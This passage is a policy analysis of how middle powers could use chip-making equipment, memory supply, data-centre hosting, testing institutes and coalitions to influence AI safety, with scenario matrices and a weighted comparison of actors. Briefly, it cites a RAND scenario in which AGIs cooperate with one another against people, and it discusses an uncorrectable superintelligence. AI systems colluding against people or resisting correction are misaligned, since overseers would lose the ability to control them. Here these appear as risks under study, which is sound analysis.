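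## Assessing a region's other levers: chips, data centres, access and joint projects

European law may not cover models that AI companies use only internally, but those companies still need memory chips, electricity and factories. Middle powers supply much of what they need. A government that controls something developers can't easily replace could ask for safety tests, prompt incident reports or access to the best models in return.

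### Chip-making equipment and memory

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Japan supplies materials and production equipment. South Korea leads in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that feeds data to AI processors. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out that the American technology industry depends on suppliers like these, just as their countries depend on American processors, models and cloud services.

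A government could use such a position by refusing export licences or threatening to. The closer the product is to a working data centre, the sooner AI developers would notice. The times below are rough guesses.

| What a government withholds | Who could do it | When AI developers would notice |
|---|---|---|
| New lithography machines | The Netherlands | After a year or more, since existing machines keep working |
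| Parts and repairs for existing machines | The Netherlands, Japan | Within months |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | When stocks run out, perhaps after a few months |
| Finished AI chips | Taiwan | Within weeks |

A Dutch ban on new machines would also hurt Taiwan before it put pressure on an AI company in California, because ASML sells to chipmakers, above all TSMC.

South Korea could act faster. Nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Each of Nvidia's Rubin chips has eight stacks of HBM. Noetra, a Japanese project to build AI for robots and factories, plans to use about 27,500 of these chips, so it will need about 220,000 stacks.

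Suppose an American developer has 4 million H100-equivalents and is adding 400,000 a month when South Korea stops exporting HBM for American AI chips. The chipmakers have enough in stock for three months. After that, Micron can supply a quarter of what they need. A year after the ban began, the developer has 6.1 million H100-equivalents, almost a third fewer than the 8.8 million it had planned. It still has all the computing power it had before the ban, so training already under way would continue.

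This would badly hurt South Korea. Its memory companies would lose some of their best customers, and Chinese developers would gain on American ones. The United States could withhold Nvidia chips and AI models from South Korea, raise tariffs, or cast doubt on its promise to defend the country. The United States also has some control over the equipment makers, because its export rules cover certain foreign machines made with American technology.

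### Why a supply threat weakens with use

Before anyone makes a threat, buyers have little reason to pay for a second source. Suppose new American memory plants would cost $60 billion, and a cut-off would cost the buyers $400 billion. If the buyers think there is a 5% chance of a cut-off, their expected loss is $20 billion, and the plants aren't worth building. If a threat raises that chance to 30%, the expected loss is $120 billion, and they start building. Withdrawing the threat won't stop them, because they now know the supplier might repeat it.

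American controls on AI chips gave China a reason to look for other suppliers, and data centres such as Horinger now run on Huawei's chips. China's dominance in rare earths, which many advanced industries need, has likewise given other countries a reason to look for new suppliers.

Substitutes take time to develop, though. A new memory plant takes two or three years to build, and nobody has matched ASML's best machines after decades of work. If the most important decisions about AI come in 2027 or 2028, a lever that works only once may be enough. The bigger problem for the Netherlands is that a ban on new machines might take effect too late.

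People disagree about whether to make such threats. Brookings thinks middle powers shouldn't use these positions to apply pressure, because that would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. Leicht thinks middle powers should mostly use them to make themselves allies worth keeping, but that a group of them that built its own frontier model might have to threaten American supplies to get the chips it needed.

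### The November supply-chain pact

On 15 November 2026, the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The declaration is part of Pax Silica, an initiative the United States began in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI. The EU joined the wider initiative on 25 June, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), after France at first opposed it.

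Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) quotes the declaration at length. The signatories agree to protect sensitive technology, including materials, software and know-how that a hostile actor could steal or buy, and critical infrastructure such as ports, energy networks and communications. They describe protecting both as "a shared endeavour" and propose five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and security and resilience.

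The pact helps its members act together against China, but it also makes it harder for them to put pressure on one another. The signatories also want to reduce "excessive dependencies", and a South Korean embargo on memory chips would show the United States that it depends too heavily on South Korean supply. For AI safety, the pact's most useful part is probably its protection against theft, which could stop a less careful developer from catching up quickly.

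It is unclear how much the signatories will do. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) found that the State Department had said it intended to give $250 million to a Pax Silica fund, but could not establish how much of this Congress had approved or how much had been spent. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean defends the initiative but reports complaints that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States.

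Two of the most important suppliers, Taiwan and the Netherlands, weren't among the ten. Taiwan takes part in Pax Silica but didn't sign the declaration in San Francisco. The American official in charge said the Netherlands was due to sign a week later with Germany and Sweden (박, 2026, *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결*).

Membership of Pax Silica may also restrict what middle powers can do without the United States. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, which Reuters reported in August, telling governments that they can't combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was a Chinese-led AI organisation with 29 founding members, but the wording is broad enough to cover a project that Japan, South Korea and Europe might start by themselves. Reuters couldn't determine whether the State Department would send the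 letter.

### Hosting data centres

Countries with spare electricity, land or money can offer to host AI companies' data centres. The Gulf states have cheap energy and plenty of capital, while Malaysia and its neighbours have attracted many data centres in recent years. A host can set conditions before it grants land and power. Once the chips arrive, it can also inspect them or cut off their electricity.

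A country hosting a data centre gains bargaining power during construction, because the company can choose another country before work starts but can't easily move billions of dollars' worth of equipment afterwards. However, a company with only 5% of its computing power in that country could survive losing it, and the host would struggle to attract another tenant. Hosting gives a government more influence when electricity is scarce everywhere and the company has nowhere else to build.

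The United States can also decide who gets the chips. On 16 November it issued a rule restricting chip exports to overseas data centres, as The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026) reported. The rule is mainly meant to stop Chinese companies from using those data centres to train models. Exporters now need licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026) notes an exemption for chips going to companies that have American headquarters or parent companies and meet reporting requirements.

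Under the rule, a Malaysian data centre can still fill up with an American company's chips, but may have trouble getting chips for a Chinese or Malaysian tenant. This makes hosts more dependent on American customers and weakens any threat to turn to other customers. In *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, Garekar (2026) writes that the rule could end South-East Asia's data-centre boom.

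Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration the day before the rule came out. By 18 November it had agreed with the United States to follow up on arrangements for "continued trusted access" to American technology, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026). Joining the pact didn't keep Singapore off the list, but good relations may still help it get licences.

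Hosting can be unpopular at home too. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines protested against a proposed Pax Silica hub about the size of 3,000 football fields.

A country that hosts data centres may do more for safety by inspecting them than by applying pressure. If states later agree to limit large training runs, someone will have to check how the chips in each country are used, and a government that already supervises the data centres and their electricity supply can start quickly.

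### Factories and testing institutes

AI companies also need factories that other people own. An AI system might design a drug, but someone still has to test it on patients and manufacture it. Leicht expects bottlenecks like these to become more valuable as AI improves, and wants governments to stop foreign investors from buying the best factories before their owners realise what they are worth.

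Brookings thinks middle powers have their best opening in robots and industrial AI, where American companies are less dominant. But China is already strong there and accounted for 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, so Brookings recommends that middle powers concentrate on hospitals, railways, power grids and other places where customers care more about who controls a system than about its price.

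This lever takes years to build, and the United States could respond by building its own factories. It also affects safety only indirectly. A country that makes indispensable robots could ask for a say in how developers test their models, but it might prefer cheaper access to them.

Public testing institutes cost far less and can produce results within weeks. Britain's AISI can test any open-weight model without permission. Developers of closed models can deny it access if they dislike its results, but refusing a respected tester is embarrassing, so AISI still has some influence over them. An institute that found a dangerous ability in a model before release could also warn hospitals and banks in its own country to prepare.

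### Securing access to the best models

Access became urgent in 2026, when the most capable models were no longer released to everyone at the same time. Project Glasswing gave organisations in more than 15 countries access to Mythos Preview, and AISI was later able to test Mythos 5. In both cases, access depended on an American company's decision and on the US government not overruling it.

In June, according to Brookings, a US export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. A European hospital with a signed contract would have lost access too.

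Leicht suggests offering American companies data centres in exchange for a promise to sell in the host country any model they sell in the United States. He would negotiate with the companies instead of the US government, because an unrelated dispute about trade or defence could easily break a treaty. The companies would have their own money at stake, so they would lobby for exemptions. The June directive shows that this protection is limited, because a contract can give Anthropic a reason to object to such an order but not a right to ignore it.

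Forethought has a more ambitious plan in two stages. Middle powers would first help the United States stay ahead of China and insist on access to frontier AI in return. They would build data centres, adopt American AI widely and invest in the leading companies once they go public. If the United States still refused, they would then threaten to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China instead. Forethought admits that this is far outside what politicians would now consider.

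Allies would later demand "kill switches" on American data centres, so that they could destroy the buildings if the United States withdrew access after developing superintelligence. In the second stage, they would demand a superintelligence that refuses to help anyone crush them.

Some of these steps could make the world more dangerous. The threat to help China works only if American officials believe it, but if they do, they have less reason to trust their allies with secrets. Kill switches would add structural risk, because in a crisis each side might strike first because it feared the other would. An ally could also destroy a data centre by mistake, or lose control of the switch to a hacker.

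In the second stage, the promise would be binding only if the United States could not retrain the AI, replace it or bomb the computers it runs on. Forethought acknowledges that this would mean permanently handing military and political power to an AI system. If that system were even slightly misaligned, nobody could correct it.

Forethought also gives reasons to doubt that stronger middle powers would be good for the world. Having more strong states may make war or racing more likely, and alerting governments to superintelligence could make it arrive sooner. On the other hand, with stronger middle powers, more democracies would survive if the American political system failed, and these countries could press the United States and China to slow down. The cheaper parts of the plan, such as data centres and investment, seem worth trying on their own.

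### Whether a region can become an important developer

A region could also build its own frontier model. Leicht estimates that a group of allied democracies would need about $500 billion over four years, and that each six months of delay would add about $100 billion. He said this in June, so by his estimate the project would now cost about $600 billion.

| Project | Scale |
|---|---|
| Allied frontier model, Leicht's June estimate | $500 billion over four years, about 3 million Blackwell-class chips |
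| Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | More than $700 billion in 2026 alone |
| The EU's planned AI gigafactories | About $35 billion, including private money |
| Japan's Noetra | About 27,500 Rubin chips |

Leicht's figure works out at $125 billion a year, slightly less than the average for the five American companies. Rich democracies could afford that together, but it is about fourteen times what the EU hopes to raise for its gigafactories. He doubts any treasury would pay its share, because the project has no clear way to earn the money back.

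Even with the money, the project would have trouble catching up. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation before Rubin, each have more than twice the capacity of an H100, so three million of them would equal at least 6 million H100s. That is over three times what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. But if OpenAI's computing power grows threefold a year, as its spending on compute does, it will pass the equivalent of 6 million H100s early in 2027. The EU doesn't expect its first gigafactories to open until about mid-2028.

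The project would also need American help. It would have to buy Nvidia's chips, and its engineers would want American coding agents, at least until they built their own. The US government has already treated Fable 5 as too dangerous for foreigners, so it would hardly welcome a foreign equivalent it couldn't control.

Brookings recommends specialising instead. Middle powers would share some computing power and basic models, use foreign models where these are safe and cheap, and compete in industrial AI. Brookings thinks this would take "several hundred billion dollars" too, although it sounds more modest than Leicht's project. The main difference is that governments could pay for part of it with money they already spend. EU public bodies spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services, and 2% of that would be €40 billion, more than the whole gigafactory programme.

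How governments organise such a project also matters. Brookings argues that Airbus succeeded because one company was responsible for building aircraft and had customers with binding orders. By contrast, Gaia-X, a European cloud project, had a standards association, little capital and no single product. Leicht would also give a joint project to one largely independent company.

South Korea is probably the closest to having a developer that matters. It produced eight of the models that Epoch AI considered notable in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China, but none of South Korea's matched the best. A middle-power company could become important in robots or medicine within a few years, but it looks unlikely to become one of the three to ten most important general developers before 2028 unless progress slows or an existing leader moves abroad.

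Some people concerned about safety wouldn't want such a project to succeed, because it would add a competitor to the race and could lose control of a system. The usual reply is that the race already has at least five American competitors and several Chinese ones, so a sixth Western company would change little. It might also be more careful than the others, and it would give its governments a place in any negotiation and engineers who understand frontier models.

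The reply works best for a project that stays well behind, since the leaders wouldn't hurry to beat it. But a project that far behind wouldn't protect its members if the United States cut off access, and one advanced enough to protect them would add to the race. The case for building one therefore depends on whether one worries more about American dominance or about loss of control. Forethought takes American dominance very seriously but still doesn't recommend that middle powers develop frontier AI, because it thinks they would find it very hard to catch up.

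### Pressing for a halt to superintelligence

Conjecture and ControlAI reject both building a rival model and relying on an ally. They argue that a middle power that can neither win the race nor stop it alone is left with a "Vassal's Wager", in which it sides with the United States or China and hopes that the winner will respect its sovereignty. The wager fails if the winner loses control of its AI, and the middle power can't prevent that.

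Their alternative is a coalition of middle powers that deters everyone, including the United States and China, from developing superintelligence. The coalition wouldn't need either country's cooperation at the start. Its members would share the burden of any retaliation, and its means of deterrence would include military force.

The main criticism is that the United States could deal with the members one at a time. Suppose ten countries join, and American tariffs and restrictions cost them $300 billion a year in total, or $30 billion each. If one leaves in return for an exemption and the United States keeps up the same total pressure, the other nine lose about $33 billion each. Every departure gives the remaining members more reason to leave, because their losses grow, reaching $60 billion each when five remain.

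A defender of the proposal concedes this weakness and suggests very heavy penalties for members that leave. But those penalties would have to be worse than what the United States could do to the members, and few middle powers depend on one another enough to make such a threat work. The coalition could still last if governments came to believe that superintelligence might kill their citizens, because a tariff exemption would then be worth very little. Nothing governments have done in 2026 suggests they believe this yet. When the November chip rule hit five countries, Singapore sought its own arrangement within two days.

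Leicht adds that a slowdown affecting everyone equally would suit China better than the United States, whose strategy depends more on advanced AI. He thinks a ban on superintelligence is too vague to enforce. He would rather ban closed loops in which AI improves itself, because governments would find these loops almost impossible to monitor.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett works, also wants to halt superintelligence but would start with the United States and China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would make them the first members of a governing council, which could later admit other states with "specific leverage over AI development". MIRI argues that not every country has to join, because a coalition that controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and cloud access could detect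 and deter development elsewhere.

The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan would matter in either plan. In MIRI's version, they would use their positions as suppliers alongside the United States and wouldn't have to withstand American retaliation. This makes MIRI's plan more realistic, provided that the United States and China want a halt. Middle powers may have more influence over whether they do as advocates than as suppliers.

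### The Netherlands, Singapore and India

The three countries in the table below have very different levers. The Netherlands controls one product that nobody else makes. Singapore is small, but many international companies buy and ship technology through it. Its government says it doesn't "condone companies using their association with Singapore" to get round other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). India has about 1.4 billion people and many software engineers, so its influence comes mainly from how it uses AI. The table's entries are judgements based on the evidence above.

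| | The Netherlands | Singapore | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest lever | Export licences for ASML's machines, parts and repairs | Checks on companies that buy chips or rent computing power | Conditions on public purchases and on services with many users |
| How quickly it works | Months for repairs, a year or more for new machines | Weeks to months | Months for purchases, years for new laws |
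| Cost of using it | Lost sales, harm to Taiwan, American retaliation | Lost business and friction with China | Slower or dearer access to AI |
| How the target could respond | The US restricts American parts, and buyers look for substitutes | Buyers move to another country | Companies delay products or offer weaker versions |
| Best use for safety | Helping to enforce an agreement that the US supports | Making it harder to evade chip controls, and testing models | Protecting users and infrastructure against misuse |
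| When it matters most | Governments agree to limit the largest training runs | Followers depend on chips they get through third countries | Harm comes mainly from how people use AI |

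## Comparing the scenarios and weighing the actors

Whether the Netherlands, Singapore or India matters most for AI safety depends on which scenario occurs, so ranking them requires comparing the scenarios and judging how likely each is.

### Eight combinations

The scenarios differ in whether one developer or several shape the outcome, whether progress is sudden or continuous, and whether the main danger is loss of control or misuse. These three distinctions give eight cases. The ratings in the table are rough judgements.

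| Developers | Progress | Main danger | How plausible | Whose decisions matter most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Sudden | Loss of control | High | The leader and its government, and beforehand its closest rivals |
| One | Sudden | Misuse | Medium, mainly if the leader is the one misusing AI | The leader's managers and staff, and its country's government, courts and army |
| One | Continuous | Loss of control | Medium, if secrecy or chips protect the lead for years | The leader, its government and its chip suppliers |
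| One | Continuous | Misuse | Low, since abilities usually spread | The leader, its resellers, and governments where its customers live |
| Several | Sudden | Loss of control | Medium, if developers share or steal a method | The least careful developer, and the American and Chinese governments |
| Several | Sudden | Misuse | Low | The least restrictive developer, its government, and defenders who prepared early |
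| Several | Continuous | Loss of control | High | Every developer near the frontier, the American and Chinese governments, and regulators that can reach those developers |
| Several | Continuous | Misuse | High | Open-weight developers, hosting companies, software maintainers, hospitals and nearly every government |

If takeoff is continuous but quick, the rows for sudden progress are the better guide to what governments can do. Structural risk has no row because it mostly makes the other two dangers worse, by pushing developers to hurry. It makes any government that can bind several competitors at once more important.

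The answers to the three questions are correlated. A sudden jump makes a single leader more likely. It also makes loss of control more likely, because the developer has less time to find the flaws in its system. Having several developers makes misuse more likely. The first and last rows therefore deserve more weight than judging each question separately would give them.

Suppose someone gives one leader a 40% chance and sudden progress a 40% chance. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be 16%, and the chance of sudden progress with several developers would be 24%. If sudden progress usually produces a single leader, the figures might be 25% and 15%. One leader and sudden progress would still have a 40% chance each, but the chance of sudden progress with several developers, the case in which an emergency agreement between developers would be most useful, would be more than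 a third lower.

The strength of this link depends on whether AI is like earlier technologies. The research organisation RAND describes one view of AGI in which rivals invest and imitate, so an early lead wears away, and another in which the leader can entrench its position permanently.

If the leading developer is American, the US government has authority over an important actor in every row. The Chinese government matters mostly when there are several developers. Software maintainers and hospitals matter in the misuse rows, mainly when progress is continuous, because a repair that takes four months to reach users would arrive too late in a two-month takeoff. A regional government such as the EU can do the most in the last two rows.

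Experts are split on the first question. For the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* (2026), more than 350 people with knowledge of AI, security, law and related fields predicted how many actors would be able to build frontier models in 2035. Of these, 46% expected two or three, while 54% expected dozens of states and other groups. Only 10% gave an answer near the middle of the scale, which is presumably where Aird's three to ten developers would fall. A plan based on the average answer would therefore prepare for an outcome that few of these experts expect.

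More than 60% of respondents thought that a government takeover of a leading AI company, or a serious accident, would concentrate the ability to build frontier models. More than 65% thought a major open-weight release would spread it. By their reasoning, recent events point in both directions. Z.ai and Moonshot have both released strong open-weight models since the survey came out in July, while the OpenAI breaches were small accidents.

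### Scenarios sorted by speed, access and power

*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman, 2026) also combines three two-way questions to get eight possible worlds: whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off for a long time, whether breakthroughs are easy or hard to copy, and whether China is racing for the frontier or waiting to imitate. Jake Sullivan was the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman built AI systems for the government.

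Their advice depends heavily on how easily superintelligence can be copied. If it is possible, hard to copy, and China is racing to build it, they think the United States might have to consider a new Manhattan Project, with export controls as tight as it can enforce. If copying is easy, a single national project would add little security, because rivals would soon have whatever it built. In that case, they favor putting more effort into protecting computer networks, public health and infrastructure. In the scenarios without superintelligence, they worry less about loss of control and more about misuse, so they too expect the kind of danger to depend on how far AI progresses.

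They define success as keeping America's advantage and using it well. They treat allies mainly as partners in American plans, so their matrix can't show when a middle power's own decision would change the outcome. They acknowledge that other countries may become important enough to include in the matrix.

*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), from the Washington think tank the Carnegie Endowment, sets out four scenarios for middle powers. They depend on the speed of progress and the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open or cheaper ones. Fast progress and a large gap produce "Chokepoint World", in which one company or a small group builds systems that others can't easily copy, and the United States has the motive and the means to keep them from foreigners. Some middle powers' best option is then to control something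 essential to the AI supply chain. The other three combinations are called "Tiered Access", "Transform or Die" and "Adopt for Advantage".

Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that supply-chain chokepoints are valuable in almost every future, and most valuable when AI threatens middle powers most. But in a fast takeoff, a measure that takes effect slowly, such as a Dutch ban on new lithography machines, would be worth much less than South Korea's control of memory chips.

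Their two dimensions don't include the kind of danger, and they focus mainly on middle powers' economic and political standing and their access to AI, which is a different aim from safety. The Netherlands could use ASML to secure access to the best American model without making that model any less likely to escape its developer's control.

In another RAND study, *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) sort futures by how centralised AGI development is and by who gains power from it. They drafted scenarios from the existing literature, then revised them after 26 interviews with AI researchers, geopolitical thinkers and former policymakers.

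| Result | Several actors race closely | One actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| The US gains power | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| US adversaries gain power | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Both lose power | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| AGI development stops | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

Each column contains four very different outcomes, so the number of developers doesn't determine who benefits. In the coalition scenario, defensive uses of AI keep up with offensive ones, and allies help the United States keep advanced chips from its rivals. In "The Wild Frontier", AGI is cheap and chips are easy to get. Governments face criminals and political radicals with powerful AI, as well as systems that malfunction.

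In "The Corked Bottle", an AI accident frightens governments into a treaty with international monitoring of data centres, but the United States and China both evade it. In "Mushroom Cloud Computing", China fears falling permanently behind and takes drastic action, perhaps against Taiwan. In both scenarios, a middle power could act before the crisis, such as by training inspectors or helping the United States and China communicate.

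Centralisation in these scenarios doesn't always match the number of developers. "Cold War 2" is in the column for several actors, although the United States and China crowd out everyone else. "The AGI Coup" is in the column for one actor, although a few companies build the AGIs, which then cooperate with one another against people.

Pavel and colleagues chose these eight futures for their impact rather than their likelihood, so it would be wrong to give each a one in eight chance. The pace of progress isn't one of their dimensions. They measure results by the power of the United States and its adversaries, so a country such as Japan or Brazil would have to work out its own position in each scenario.

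People often disagree about policy because they expect different scenarios. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to a new AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought there was, and those who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response.

One way to handle this is to look for policies that would be useful in several scenarios. *AI Preparedness*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, does this with twenty policy options and five paths for AI. In these paths, progress levels off, a few companies dominate, the United States and China race, countries cooperate, or AI automates its own improvement. CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures* describes the path where progress levels off, in which models still make mistakes on basic reasoning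 tasks in 2026. That hasn't happened, so this path now deserves less weight.

### Europe 2031 and its critics

*Europe 2031* (2026), by Juijn, Petropoulos and colleagues, describes a single scenario. In 2027, an open-weight model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos sets off a wave of ransomware attacks. Organisations that had switched to weaker European AI suffer most, and the attacks ease only after the United States and China ban open frontier models. In 2029, the United States rations its best AI by country and halves the American computing power allocated to most of Europe. By 2031, Europe's only remaining source of leverage is ASML, and the White House demands control of it. Europe can become an American protectorate, side with China or face isolation.

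To prevent this, Juijn, Petropoulos and their co-authors recommend enormous investment in data centres and chips, a coalition of middle powers, labour laws that make it easier to adopt AI, and a focus on robotics and industrial AI. They also want politicians to offer a hopeful account of what AI could do for society. They take misuse and misaligned AI very seriously and think the worst cases could end in human extinction. But they largely left these risks out of the story because they wanted to show how Europe could become strong enough to do something about them.

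Weiler (2026), in *Europe 2031: A Response, and Call for Open-Ended Inquiry*, calls the choice of story "a bit arbitrary" and says others would fit what we know equally well. In one of her alternatives, Europe weakens its standards to build data centres and neglects international efforts to slow AI down, while American companies stay as powerful as before. In another, advances leak so quickly that losing access to the newest models does European industry little harm.

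Weiler says the story rests on several unstated assumptions. One is that having data centres in Europe would protect Europe from American pressure, even though the leading AI companies would still be in the United States. Another is that building them wouldn't speed up dangerous progress, or that it wouldn't matter if it did. A third is that the main conflict is between countries, when it might be between a few very powerful companies and everyone else.

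A commenter replied that the story was meant to make people act, not to assess the risks in detail, and that Europe can't do much about any AI risk if it has no power. Weiler largely agreed that stories are good for making people act, but she worried that many readers would skip the more careful analysis published beside the story and conclude that only one response made sense.

Frederike Kaltheuner (2026), in *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast*, makes a similar criticism in more detail. She lists five premises that all have to be true:

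1. AI changes society within years, with little resistance or delay.
2. The leaders' advantage is real and lasts.
3. The best models make their owners, and the countries that host them, rich.
4. Countries that use those models get enough of the benefit to justify the price.
5. Europe can compete in robotics and industrial AI.

A scenario can be unlikely even if each of its premises is likely. If each of the five premises had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be 0.8^5, or 33%. The real figure would probably be higher, because some of the premises make others more likely.

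Kaltheuner's other main point is that the story shows only the harm from ignoring a real danger, not what would be lost by preparing for one that doesn't come. Europe would need about 55 gigawatts of AI computing capacity by 2031, up from about 2 now. Running it all year would take about 480 terawatt-hours of electricity, more than Germany used in 2024. She also finds the plan contradictory, because Europe would rely on American guarantees of access, but in the story the United States cuts Europe's allocation as soon as computing power becomes scarce.

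The story, published in June 2026, predicted an open-weight model comparable to Mythos in 2027. According to Anthropic, such models had already arrived by the end of September 2026. The wave of ransomware attacks that the story predicted would follow hasn't appeared, but there has been little time for it.

Weiler and Kaltheuner are right that one story can't show which actors deserve attention. *Europe 2031* usefully describes a plausible way for Europe to lose its influence. But ASML matters so much at the end because the story has removed Europe's other sources of influence by then. In a story about biological misuse, a European DNA-synthesis company might matter more.

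### A weighted comparison

To compare actors across scenarios, one can multiply each actor's influence in a scenario by the chance of that scenario, then add up the results. An actor's influence is the share of the risk that its decisions could remove. The following invented example merges the eight cases into three. In A, one developer leads. In B and C, there are several developers, and the main danger is loss of control in B and misuse in C.

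| Scenario | Probability | Influence of a regional government | Influence of the leading state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: one leader | 40% | 0.5% | 30% |
| B: several developers, loss of control | 35% | 2% | 20% |
| C: several developers, misuse | 25% | 5% | 12% |
| Weighted total | | 2.15% | 22% |

The regional government's total is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 2 + 0.25 × 5 = 2.15%. The leading state's is 0.4 × 30 + 0.35 × 20 + 0.25 × 12 = 22%, about ten times as much.

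If one leader is much more likely, with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, the regional government's total falls to 1.25% and the leading state's rises to 26.2%, about 21 times the regional government's. This doubles the ratio but doesn't change the order, and no set of probabilities could, because the leading state has more influence in every scenario. The ratio could range from 2.4, if C were certain, to 60, if A were certain.

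The totals also help the regional government decide what to prepare for. With the first set of probabilities, C is the least likely scenario but contributes 1.25 points to the government's total, more than half, while A, the most likely, contributes only 0.2. The government should therefore put more effort into misuse than C's probability alone would suggest.

Merging eight cases into three hides the effect of pace. The regional government's 2% in B could be a weighted average of 0.5% if progress is sudden and 2.5% if it is continuous, given a one in four chance of sudden progress. If it became clear that progress would be sudden, the figure would fall to 0.5%, even though the number of developers and the main danger had stayed the same.

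The calculation also treats the probabilities as fixed, but governments can change them. Sullivan and Feldman note that American export controls can make it harder for others to catch up. This might turn B or C into A, and the 22% doesn't include that influence. A regional government that helped enforce the controls would share some of this influence, even if it had little say in what the leader did afterwards.

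The result also depends on which outcome is measured. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* argues that countries without frontier developers matter greatly for how advanced AI affects people's lives. A regional government might control 2% of the worldwide risk of catastrophe but 30% of the damage that a wave of hacking would do to its own hospitals. Both figures can be right, but they belong in separate columns because they measure influence over different outcomes.

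### Importance and the value of extra effort

A foundation deciding where to send one more person should consider how important each actor is, how many people already work on influencing it, and how open it is to influence.

If we assume for simplicity that every doubling of the number of people trying to influence an actor achieves the same amount, one more person is worth roughly *I* × *k* / *N*, where *I* is the actor's importance, *k* is its openness to influence and *N* is the number of people already trying to influence it. Suppose 800 people try to influence the leading state and 40 try to influence the regional government, and both governments are equally open (*k* = 1).

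| | Leading state | Regional government |
|---|---|---|
| People already working on it | 800 | 40 |
| Value of one more person, first set of probabilities | 22 / 800 = 0.028 | 2.15 / 40 = 0.054 |
| Value of one more person, second set | 26.2 / 800 = 0.033 | 1.25 / 40 = 0.031 |

The leading state gets 20 times as much attention as the regional government, so one more person achieves more by working on the leading state only if that state is more than 20 times as important. With the first set, it is about 10 times as important, so one more person achieves almost twice as much by working on the regional government. With the second set, it is about 21 times as important, so one more person achieves slightly more by working on the leading state. The best place for the next person therefore changes, even though the leading state is more important in both sets.

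Openness can also change the ranking. If the regional government were half as easy to influence, its value with the first set of probabilities would fall to 0.027, just below the leading state's. Officials might be easy to meet but unable to act, or have power but have already made up their minds. Work on one actor can also harm work on another. If Leicht is right that foreign rules make American safety advocates look like importers of European regulation, some of the work in Brussels would make the work in Washington harder.

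Middle powers may get too little attention. Leicht argues in *The Awareness Gap* that these countries underestimate how fast AI is improving, while most discussion of international AI policy is about the United States and China. It may take little effort to tell a government about something important it has missed. But Aird thought in 2022 that the EU was probably getting enough attention already, so it would be a mistake to treat all middle powers alike. Jakarta might have far fewer people working on AI safety than Brussels, but also less influence.

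The formula fails when small efforts achieve nothing. If a testing institute needs 50 people before developers will work with it, the 41st person is worth little unless nine more follow. The foundation should then compare the total cost of reaching 50 people with what the institute could do at that size.

### Mistakes and their signs

Scenarios often combine assumptions that could each be true without the others, as the 2022 comparison of a slow and a fast takeoff for the EU did. The problem shows when real events fit none of the scenarios. A good check is to change one assumption and see whether the others have to change too. If they don't, the scenario should be split.

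The 2.15% in the example has more digits than anyone could justify, because the regional government's influence over misuse might be anything from 1% to 10%. Its total would then be between 1.15% and 3.4%, which makes the leading state about 6 to 19 times as important. That range is good enough to say which government matters more, but not to decide between two regional governments with totals of 2.1% and 2.3%.

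One alternative is to give no probabilities. The Center for a New American Security's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) examines how AGI could affect competition between the United States and China without judging whether or when AGI will arrive. This avoids invented numbers, but a funder choosing which of two futures to prepare for still needs some idea of which is more likely.

It is easiest to count a lever twice when several actors share it. Suppose Dutch control of ASML's exports could remove 1% of the risk. An analyst might credit 1% each to the Netherlands, the EU and a coalition of middle powers, and conclude that Europe and its partners control 3%. But if the Dutch government refused to act, all three contributions would disappear. The analyst should ask what each actor could still do if the others did nothing. Shares that add up to more than 100% can also be a sign of double counting,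 but not always. If a treaty needs both the United States and China, either can make it fail, so each has a 100% share of control over its failure and adding the two shares is meaningless.

People also tend to choose scenarios in which their own country matters. A European might start from ASML, an American from an American lead, and a Singaporean from chips that pass through third countries. The usual sign of this bias is that the home country is important in every scenario on the list. The best remedy is to write down a plausible future in which it hardly matters and estimate the probability of that future honestly. In such a future for the EU, one American developer might make a sudden leap with a model it uses only internally, before the Commission has finished its first investigation.
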